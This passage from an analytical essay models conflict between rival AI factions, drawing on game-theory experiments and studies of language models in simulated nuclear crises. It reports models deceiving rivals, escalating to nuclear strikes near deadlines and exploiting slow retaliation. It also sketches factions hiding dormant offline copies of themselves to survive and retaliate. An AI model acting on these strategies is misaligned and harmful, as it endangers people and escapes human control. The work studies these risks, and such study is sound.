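The result depends on A's beliefs about the danger. A would cheat if it thought doing so would raise the chance of war from 5% to less than 7.5%. It would also cheat if it expected B to cheat and thought that being the only one to keep to the delay would leave the chance of war above 15%. If A preferred a successful attack to peace, no agreement of this kind would restrain it.

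A can get part of the benefit without an agreement. Each side responds to the other, so a delay on one side slows the whole loop. If A waits one second before each response and B takes 10 milliseconds, 25 exchanges last about 13 seconds instead of a quarter of a second. If both wait, they last 25 seconds. A would have to limit the delay to changes in its alert level, because in the 2-second network attack a one-second wait would use up its whole decision time.

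### How far factions resemble traders

Markets may be a poor guide to factions because traders have to keep trading to make money. The 16 fast accounts in the E-mini study normally took part in about a third of all trading and together made about six trades a second. A faction can do well by doing nothing, and it could ignore any change in B's alert level below a certain size, so small disturbances would end at the first exchange. If factions are designed to hold back like this, g could be well below 1 for everything except a large and obvious threat.

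Some evidence suggests that people respond mildly to the loss of machines. The Forge cites wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost aircraft with a crew. But The Forge argues from real incidents that leaders take more risks when no lives are at stake. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States launched cyberattacks instead. An AI faction might not regard its machines as expendable, since it depends on them to survive and pursue its goals.

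*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that claims about AI and escalation rest mostly on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and often overlook how better information can reduce tension. In early 2023 CSIS ran two wargames with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. They were not told that the organisers had scripted the rival to escalate in each of three rounds.

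CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups that differed only in whether they knew how much AI the rival used. In the first round, the groups did not differ significantly in their choice of diplomatic, economic, informational and military measures, or in how escalatory those measures were. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of measures. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the later rounds.

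One difference was statistically significant. After the rival's large conventional attack in the third round, players who did not know about its AI hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They hoped that a strong response would make up for what they did not know and end the fighting. In the alert model, that kind of uncertainty would raise g.

CSIS treats the mostly null results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the design cannot support such a broad conclusion. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about the AI, not the effect of the AI itself. With 29 players, only large differences were likely to show up. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and more levels of AI capability.

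People also made every decision in these games, with time to talk between moves. Some wanted to slow their own operations to leave room for diplomacy, and others considered disrupting the rival's decision systems to give its human leaders a chance to respond. A faction would show similar caution only if its AI systems had learned to or its goals gave it a reason to.

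## How AI models behave under deadlines

Researchers can partly test whether current AI systems have learned such caution by having language models play the leaders in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models it tested escalated in some form, in rare cases to nuclear weapons, but those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a simulated nuclear crisis had a deadline.

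A deadline can put several kinds of pressure on a decision-maker, and Payne's experiment did not apply all of them. Its result is therefore less direct evidence that haste leads to war than it appears to be.

### Three kinds of time pressure

Faction A may simply have little time to think, as in the 2-second network attack.

A's dealings with B may instead have a fixed end, which shortens A's time horizon even if it has weeks to think. Suppose A can gain 10 units by seizing one of B's sites, but would then lose 4 units to B's retaliation in every later round. If three rounds remain after the seizure, A loses 2 units overall. If A seizes the site in the last round, B has no chance to retaliate and A keeps all 10.

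A may also face a closing window of advantage, meaning that its chance to attack successfully is about to disappear. If B will finish copying its data to safe sites within an hour, an attack that would work now will soon fail, although the rivalry will continue. Faster reasoning lets A think more before a deadline, but it does not change when the game ends or keep the window open.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

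Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action first. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. A limited nuclear strike scored 450, a threat to destroy the rival's cities 850, and an attack on its capital and population centres 1,000. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

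Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory would win. The wins reported below exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
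| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores in each game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in deadline games. A score of 175 means that a state moves nuclear weapons forward, and 900 falls between threatening cities and giving a final warning. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every deadline game.

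The other two models hardly changed. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. Its win rate fell largely because GPT-5.2, which had lost all three of their open-ended games, won all three with deadlines. In one of the deadline games, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. A rival's restraint early in a crisis may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do at the end.

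No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in. The rules probably contributed too, because the less aggressive side lost territory, and territory decided who won.

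### Signals, deception and accidents

Claude's actions matched its signals 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. At low levels of conflict, 84% of Claude's actions matched. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases. Its rivals had a record of past turns that showed this pattern, but they did not adapt to it.

Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting a reputation for restraint. In one game with a 20-turn deadline, it behaved cautiously for 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes on turn 19, when Gemini expected a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 had signalled exactly the strikes it chose, but Gemini could not see the signal in time. GPT-5.2's behavior could reflect either deliberate deception or holding back until defeat was near.

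In the simulation, each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew the change was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns. Although the models were prompted to consider it, none ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Faction A could face the same problem with its unexplained signal, since B may have an innocent explanation and choose not to give it.

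### What Payne's deadline tested

The deadline in Payne's study was the end of the game, and the models had no time limit on their reasoning. They completed the same three stages on every turn in both kinds of game. The results are therefore evidence of how models behave when a game has a fixed end, and perhaps when an opportunity is about to close, but not when they have less time to think.

On the last turn of a contest with Claude over mining rights, GPT-5.2 made a limited nuclear strike and won. It had written that there was "no future turn to recover", which suggests that the fixed end influenced its decision. The strike could still gain territory, but Claude had no later turn in which to hit back.

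The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, so the effects of time and stakes are hard to separate. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power, while two of the four deadline scenarios described a threat to the state's survival. Payne accepts that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time. The mining contest offers a partial check because its stakes were economic. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both its games there.

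In one scenario with a 15-turn deadline, each side was told that the other was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4, with 11 turns left, and wrote that its window for pre-emption was closing. GPT-5.2, by contrast, stayed restrained in earlier runs without an enforced deadline, even when told that only pre-emption would save it, but Payne does not give the number of runs. Claude began by standing its forces down because it doubted the intelligence.

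All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated actions it had chosen at levels 725 and 950. The rule does not explain GPT-5.2's overall change, because replacing those two results with the levels it chose lowers its median peak only from 900 to about 790.

The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, chance alone would still produce a split at least as lopsided as 0 wins in 4 games and 6 in 8 about 6% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

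### Fixed ends in other games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game is repeated, a player can punish a defection in the next round, unless it happened in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models, including in games they knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round 9 and defected in round 10, when it could no longer be punished. Other models ignored the end or defected from the start. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which would cooperate even after a betrayal.

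A longer horizon can make models more cooperative. In *SODE* (2026), a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) cooperated more and waited longer before first defecting when the prompt emphasized a long future. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a game with no final round, in which players could gossip about one another's past behaviour. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode, cooperated nearly 100% of the time.

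In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nuclear decisions by having nine models each advise a state in the tenth and last round of a contest over a resource. Only that state had nuclear weapons, its rival could not retaliate, and its leaders expected to win, according to the prompt. Touchent varied which side was ahead and ran each version 30 times.

With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly and had no other way to win. This resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games, where the fixed end had the most effect when a model was about to lose. In Touchent's test, however, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when far ahead. The test has no earlier round for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the game ending from the effect of there being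 no retaliation.

### Goals, wording and chance

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), the closest thing to a replication of Payne's study, found much less escalation. It simulated a border crisis between two nuclear states in which the models set their own aims and could describe any move they liked. Both sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the instruction led to nuclear use.

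They suggest that the objective caused the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. They also cannot tell whether their first games were calmer than Payne's because the models had no set goals or because the models were free to invent moves. If they are right about objectives, the calmer games are weak evidence of how AI factions would behave, since such factions by definition pursue goals that conflict with their rivals'.

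Payne had found restraint in an earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025). Models took more risks when they faced losses, but they chose to escalate in only 1 of more than 700 decisions about international crises. In a civilian scenario, they took the equivalent gamble 85.6% of the time when facing losses. Payne thought words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" led the models to act as responsible leaders.

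Newer models remain sensitive to prompt wording. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. Prompts that emphasised coercion made all eight more escalatory, while prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how wording and chance affect models' answers. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every question five times. Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of its answers about escalation. This share rose for three of the eight models when the scenarios included sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. The survival language in some of Payne's deadline scenarios could therefore account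 for part of his results.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Payne's pairs of models usually met only once in each scenario, so a second tournament might have produced different winners. Results may not carry over even between models from the same company. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to strike depended heavily on the enemy's nationality, while Claude Opus 5.5's did not.

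### Thinking time and cooperation

None of these crisis experiments limited how long a model could think. Wen and colleagues did set time limits in their real-time games, but those games measured skill at tasks such as steering a snake. The closest evidence on restraint comes from economic games in which researchers varied how much a model reasoned before it answered.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) follows up a disputed finding that people who decide faster cooperate more. It used a public goods game with four players. Each player could keep some points or put them into a pot, which was doubled and divided equally. Every point contributed returned only half a point to the giver, so each player earned more by keeping their points, but the group earned the most if everyone contributed.

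GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and 33% when it worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning, running 100 trials of each.

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96% (GPT-4o) | 20% (o1) |
| Google | 100% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2% (Flash Thinking) |
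| DeepSeek | 23% (V3) | 0% (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93% (the same model with extended thinking) |

The o1 model took an average of 26 seconds to respond in these economic games, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-4o. It was also less likely to give up points to punish players who had behaved selfishly, so its extra reasoning made it withdraw from the group without making it more aggressive. In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. Li and Shirado had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so a known final round cannot explain the difference.

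If this pattern carried over to a crisis, a faction forced to answer at once might cooperate more than one with time to think, contrary to the usual worry about speed. But refusing to share points is very different from attacking a rival, and the models in most of the table's pairs differ in their training as well as in how long they think.

Tests that vary the amount of reasoning within a single model give mixed results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a 15-round public goods game in which seven players could also pay to reward or punish one another. OpenAI's o1 models contributed much less than models without built-in reasoning. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 of 20 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

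At the high setting, 66% of contributions were at least 15 tokens and 30% were no more than 5, a split not visible in the average. At the low setting, these shares were 0% and 7%. Even so, average earnings per round fell from 43.7 tokens at the low setting to 37.0 at the high setting.

More thinking can also make a model better at deception. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon, a game in which secret saboteurs try to make a team's missions fail. The model's average thinking time per decision was 7.5 seconds at its low setting, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. At the two higher settings, saboteurs let early missions succeed to gain trust in 9 of 12 games. At the low setting, they did so in none of 6 games but in 27 of 76 others, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

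### Whether more reasoning brings restraint

In crises, the content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Touchent added an instruction to some prompts telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English. In the version where Sonnet's side was already winning, this raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the instruction asked for analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. In the original English runs, without either instruction, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not.

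In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), prompting models in a wargame to reflect on de-escalation cut violent escalation by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear actions. But the instruction itself, rather than the reflection, may have caused the reduction, and making the models' answers less random also cut violence by more than 80%. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes other simulations in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices.

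More reasoning has therefore not reliably produced more restraint. It may instead bring a model's choices closer to whatever its goals and incentives favor. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Gemini played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to itself. If similar players behave as the study describes, defecting was the better choice below 50% similarity and cooperating was better above it. As similarity rose, Gemini moved gradually from defecting to cooperating at low reasoning effort but switched sharply at high effort.

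Recent reasoning models also respond strongly to how their partners behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, taken together, cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. A faction made of such models might stay peaceful towards a peaceful rival but react strongly to one that seemed hostile, even if it had misread the rival.

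The running example also differs from a prisoner's dilemma because A prefers peace even to a successful first strike. The reasoning that makes a model selfish in a public goods game would therefore make A more restrained, as long as A thought B was unlikely to attack. If A gained more from attacking first than from peace, the same reasoning would favour a strike.

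## Whether fast retaliation removes the gain from striking first

Whether A gains more from a strike than from peace depends partly on how quickly B can respond. If an attack does its harm gradually, and the victim's response ends the attacker's advantage, a surprise attacker gains only what it can take during the reaction lag, the time between a hostile act and the response to it. Two factions that responded within milliseconds would then gain almost nothing by attacking each other, so speed would make a crisis safer. This argument also counts against agreed delays like those in financial markets, since a faction that waits a second before responding lets its attacker keep gaining for that second.

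Economists have developed and tested the argument with games in which players can change their moves at any moment.

### What a defector gains before the response

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had people play prisoner's dilemmas in which earnings built up over 60 seconds. In the version that made cooperation hardest, each player earned at a rate of 10 while both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector earned 18 and the other player earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 8.

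Suppose a player's rival will cooperate to the end unless provoked, and will then defect for the rest of the game. If the player defects with r seconds left, they earn 18 during the rival's reaction lag, L, and 8 afterwards. If they keep cooperating, they earn 10 throughout. Defecting pays when

18L + 8(r − L) > 10r,

which simplifies to r < 5L. With a lag of half a second, defection pays only in the last 2.5 seconds. With a lag of 7.5 seconds, it pays from 37.5 seconds before the end. With a lag of 10 milliseconds, it would pay only in the last twentieth of a second.

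However, the rival can make the same calculation. If both players expect a defection near the end, each wants to defect just before the other, which makes an even earlier defection attractive. In a game with a fixed number of moves, this reasoning extends back to the first move, so perfectly rational players never cooperate.

Friedman and Oprea answer with an idea the economist Roy Radner published in 1986. The unravelling requires players to chase very small gains. A player who cooperates until the rival defects may do slightly worse than one who guessed the rival's timing exactly, but with these payoffs the loss is never more than 16 points multiplied by the fraction of the game that the lag takes up. A whole game of mutual cooperation is worth 10 points.

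| Reaction lag | Most a player can lose by waiting for the rival to defect | Loss from defecting 30 seconds before the rival would have |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | 2 points | 0.75 points |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.13 points | 0.98 points |

When players react quickly, defecting too early is a worse mistake than waiting too long, and a player who does not know the rival's plans can safely wait. Waiting too long is the worse mistake when reactions are slow.

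Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, reached a stronger conclusion by dividing time into ever finer steps. In the limit, there is no last moment before the end, so the unravelling cannot start. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, they repeatedly discarded every strategy that was never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, which left only cooperation from start to finish.

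James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod (1993) reached a less encouraging result. They assumed that a player could not reverse a move for a short interval, then shrank that interval to zero. They found that almost any pattern of play could be stable if it gave each player at least the payoff from mutual defection. Fast reactions therefore make lasting cooperation possible, but theorists disagree about whether rational players would settle on it.

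### What people did in continuous time

Friedman and Oprea tested this on students, who played anonymously and met a new partner in each game. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time and saw the other's choice at once. A second version divided the 60-second game into eight steps of 7.5 seconds. In the third, each player made a single choice. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after some practice.

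| Defector's rate | Rate if both defect | Continuous | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In the continuous games, players typically responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds. At that lag, according to the formula for the hardest payoffs, players gain from defecting only in the last 3.1 seconds. Mutual cooperation in those games typically ended about 2.5 seconds before time ran out.

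In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of steps from 2 to 60. With two or four steps, cooperation never took hold. It rose almost in a straight line as the steps became shorter, and nearly reached the continuous-time level with one-second steps. For the hardest payoffs, their theory predicts no cooperation if the lag is longer than about 4.7 seconds, or 8% of the game.

The prediction depends on the reaction lag as a share of the game's length, so faster reactions would not help if the whole confrontation sped up equally. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, tested this in a game closer to a crisis between factions. Two players each decide when to enter a market. Together they do best if both wait until 40% of the game has passed, but each would do better still by entering a little before the other. Calford's doctoral thesis (2016)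 contains an earlier version of the study and gives the details.

When players could enter only at fixed points four seconds apart, nearly all entered at the first opportunity. To remove the reaction lag, the experimenters stopped the game clock for five seconds whenever someone entered, so the other player could respond at the same moment of game time. With this pause, nearly everyone waited until about the 40% mark.

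Calford and Oprea next let the clock run, which restored a natural reaction lag of about half a second, and varied the length of the game. The median player entered after 2% of the time in 10-second games, 19% in 60-second games, and just under a third in 280-second games. Players reacted equally quickly at all three lengths, but half a second gave much less of an advantage in the longest game.

Fear that the rival would enter first seems to explain the timing. For each moment, Calford and Oprea calculated how confident a player had to be that the rival would wait before waiting was the better choice. Players tended to enter at about the moment when the required confidence passed 50%. When the relative lag was shorter, the required confidence stayed below 50% for longer.

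### Known endings and random ones

The end of a game matters less when players can respond quickly. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) compared prisoner's dilemmas of known length with ones that ended at random. In games of about 60 seconds, median cooperation was 84% with a known ending and 85% with a random one. In games of about 20 seconds, it was 79% with a known ending and 47% with a random one.

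This reverses the usual result for games played in slow rounds, where a known ending reduces cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues think that random endings slowed learning. Some of those games lasted only a few seconds, so defectors sometimes came out ahead, and players took longer to learn that they usually did better by cooperating. With practice, players also cooperated for longer before the final defection. In the 60-second games with a known ending, cooperation at first broke down about 18 seconds before the end, but by the last few games it broke down only 7 seconds before the end.

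These results may help explain why a deadline had such a large effect on GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Those games had at most 20 turns, and a model could not answer a strike until the next turn, so they resembled the eight-step dilemma more than the continuous one. But each person in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment played 23 games, while a faction may have only one crisis to learn from.

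Language models also take advantage of slow retaliation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had copies of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 play a 60-second dilemma in which each move took effect after a delay. The researchers told the models about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay. Both models cooperated most with no delay and much less with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds. One agent noticed that its partner had not retaliated, took this for patience, and defected.

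Cooperation partly recovered at delays of 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to fewer rounds of revenge, since each round took longer. The recovery may therefore be largely due to the short games, because a 60-second game has room for only about three 20-second delays. They also ran only ten trials for each delay. Every agent had the same highly agreeable personality, and more ruthless agents might not have returned to cooperation at all.

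### When the first blow prevents a response

In all of these experiments, a defection reduced the victim's earnings but left it able to defect in return. An attack on a faction might destroy its ability to retaliate.

Suppose B's surprise attack can disable 60 of A's 100 units of computing capacity, at a steady rate, and that A's response stops the attack. A's loss then depends on how quickly it responds and how long the full attack would take.

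| Duration of the attack | A's reaction lag | A's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 second | 3 units |
| 2 seconds | 1 second | 30 units |
| 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 3 units |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 60 units |

In the last row, the attack ends before A can do anything, so B gets its whole gain at once. This is the knockout condition, in which a strike disables the victim's response before the victim can react. A longer attack can also meet this condition if its first tenth of a second cuts the links between A's sites, because the surviving hardware may then be unable to organise a response.

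If attacks and reactions both became ten times faster, A's loss would stay the same. Beyond a certain point, though, further speed favours the attacker, because A cannot react faster than its signals can cross the world, while software that B has planted in advance does not have to wait for a signal.

Psychologists have studied the preemptive strike game, in which a first strike prevents retaliation. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes a version in which two players each receive 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds to decide whether to press a button, without seeing what the other is doing. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike. If neither presses, both keep all their money. A player who cares only about money and is sure of being first should press if the chance that the other will press is above 10%, because pressing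 costs a tenth as much as being struck.

In a study of this game, *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57% of players attacked when both had a button. When only one player had a button, 32% of those players attacked, although they had nothing to fear. The difference suggests that fear of being struck first drove many of the attacks, even though both players did best if nobody pressed. The experiment differs too much from the continuous dilemmas to compare them directly, but it shows that peace can be fragile when the first strike is decisive.

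### Responding before the blow lands

If B's strike would disable A's response before A could react, A can respond only by launching on warning, which means acting on signs that a strike is coming. This brings back the problem of false alarms. A would also have to shorten its checks. If its decision time fell from 1 second to 0.2 seconds, the share of false alarms it could not resolve in time would rise from the earlier estimate of 0.9% to 39%. A quicker response reduces what B can gain by surprise but makes A more likely to start a war by mistake.

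The continuous dilemmas avoided this trade-off because each player saw exactly what the other had done. Bigoni and colleagues warn that if players saw each other's actions imperfectly, cooperation might be harder or even impossible to sustain when they act frequently.

Players in Friedman and Oprea's experiment could also repair mistakes easily. When one player broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed it in 85% of cases. Usually the defector returned to cooperation first, but sometimes the victim did. A faction that has disabled its rival's data centres cannot undo the attack so easily.

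Fast reactions should therefore help most in dealings made up of small, reversible steps. Friedman and Oprea's results prompted a question on the blog Overcoming Bias about which rapidly changeable actions might help nations cooperate. A might supply B with electricity in exchange for computing time. If B stopped delivering, A could cut the power within milliseconds, so B would gain almost nothing by cheating. This arrangement could keep both sides trading fairly, but it would not protect either from an attack that left it unable to retaliate.

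### Retaliation that can wait

Survivable retaliation, the ability to hit back even after absorbing the rival's best first strike, removes the need for a fast response because a retaliatory strike can do its full damage whenever it lands. In the continuous dilemma, by contrast, punishment only cuts the defector's earnings from a rate of 10 to a rate of 8, so it has to start early to cancel the gain from defecting.

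Suppose B would gain 20 units by attacking if A did not retaliate, but would end up 60 units worse off if it did. B can expect to lose by attacking if the chance of retaliation is above 25%, whether retaliation comes after a second or a week. Being able to respond later also raises A's launch threshold.

The preemptive strike game gives some evidence that safety makes people less aggressive. In one version, players also had a second button that limited their own losses. When both sides could strike, only 13% attacked, while 46% chose protection. The second button was a defence, not a way to retaliate, but it also reduced the need to strike first.

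A could preserve its ability to retaliate by dispersing copies of itself, each with some means of damaging B's hardware. If each copy independently has a 20% chance of surviving B's best strike, the chance that at least one survives is 89% with ten copies and 99% with 20. Each copy must be able to act alone, because the strike may have cut its links to the others.

A could also delay retaliation deliberately. It might keep a dormant copy of itself offline and have it wake once a day to look for signals from the rest of A. The copy would retaliate only after several days of silence, and after confirming that A's main sites had been destroyed. B would gain nothing by attacking faster, and a sensor error lasting a few seconds could not trigger the response.

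The Soviet Union built a similar system called Perimeter, which Michael Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. The danger in any such system is that a broken link may look the same as a destroyed headquarters. A's dormant copy would have days to tell the two apart, but if it stayed out of contact, it might miss the news that a crisis had ended peacefully.

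### Confidence and dangerous automation

If confidence in retaliation discourages risky uses of AI, as Horowitz argues, then a state that fears losing all its weapons may find automatic warning or launch systems more attractive, even if they are unreliable. He suggests that this difference in confidence may be why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has explored uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea and Pakistan might be even more tempted. The states with the least secure forces may also be the least willing to sign an agreement that keeps humans in control of launches.

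The reasoning is persuasive but untested. The Russian case also fits another explanation he gives, that autocratic leaders distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines.

Faction A can either follow a simple rule that fires on warning or reason more slowly and wait for better evidence. A can wait if it is confident that it could hit back later. If it isn't, it has the same reason as an insecure state to rely on the fast rule.

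### Whether the retaliation would survive

Dispersed copies provide less safety than the calculation suggests if they share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B has found a weakness that disables every copy at once. The chance that at least one of 20 copies survives then falls from 99% to 89%, and adding copies cannot raise it above 90%.

The danger is greater than this average implies, because B can choose when to strike. If B has not found the flaw, retaliation is almost certain and B stays at peace. If it has, it can attack knowing that A cannot hit back, while A still thinks itself 90% safe. A could reduce this risk by running its copies on different software and hardware, but they would then be harder to coordinate and might not pursue its goals in exactly the same way.

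B may also locate the copies. Horowitz describes a similar worry that drones, undersea sensors and AI that combines their data could track nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers. He doubts this would be enough for a successful first strike. An attacker would have to follow launchers across a whole country and hit them all, and the launchers could move before its weapons arrived. At sea, it would need a vast number of quiet, long-lasting sensors.

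A's copies would have less of this protection if they were online, because a network attack can arrive almost as soon as B finds them. Disconnecting them would force B to use slower, physical weapons.

A cannot easily measure how safe it is, since the only complete test would be B's best strike. Tests may also become outdated quickly. A faction that had judged its defences by GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, would have badly underestimated the Astra models that followed. A may leave itself open to a disarming strike if it overestimates its ability to retaliate, or adopt launch-on-warning unnecessarily if it underestimates that ability.

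A hidden copy deters B only if B knows or suspects that it exists, but any proof A offers might help B find it.

Retaliation may deter factions less than it deterred the nuclear superpowers, which could hide their submarines but not their cities. Each superpower's weapons were therefore safe while much of what it valued remained exposed. If a faction cared mainly about the survival of its software, dispersing copies would protect both its weapons and what it valued, so it would have less to fear from retaliation. If it also cared about computing capacity, its data centres would still be exposed, because it could not hide or move them quickly.

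If B copies its data to distant sites, A will find it hard to tell why. B may be trying to ensure that it can still retaliate after an attack, which would give it less reason to strike in haste and make A safer too. But the same copies would help B survive A's retaliation if B attacked first.

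## Using the time to verify a rival's intentions

A could use its decision time to find out which explanation is true. If both factions reason fast, they might question each other, exchange evidence and settle the matter before either has to act.

Clifton lists private information, such as B's reason for copying its data, among the causes of needless war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks this cause is especially likely to apply between AI systems and people, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret. A and B could at least copy and run each other's software, but a neural network may still be hard for another neural network to understand.

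### From a question to a promise

A full check has five steps. Faction A asks faction B what it is doing, B discloses evidence, A confirms that B is running what it disclosed, A infers what B will do, and both sides bind themselves to the result.

| Step | What takes the time | Does faster reasoning shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A message and its reply | Hardly |
| Disclose | Choosing what to show, then sending it | Only the choosing |
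| Confirm | Checking signatures from B's chips, or inspecting its sites | Hardly |
| Infer | Reading code, running tests, analysing the network | Yes, if the evidence is sufficient |
| Bind | Changing software, or moving and dismantling hardware | Only the software part |

Asking B takes about 200 milliseconds, even across the world. A learns little from B's answer alone, because a hostile B would also claim to be doing maintenance. The models in Payne's games, similarly, often did more than they had announced. A learns more if B backs its answer with an action that would put a hostile B at a disadvantage, such as switching off some of the machines it would need for an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses such costly signals as a way for the United States to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

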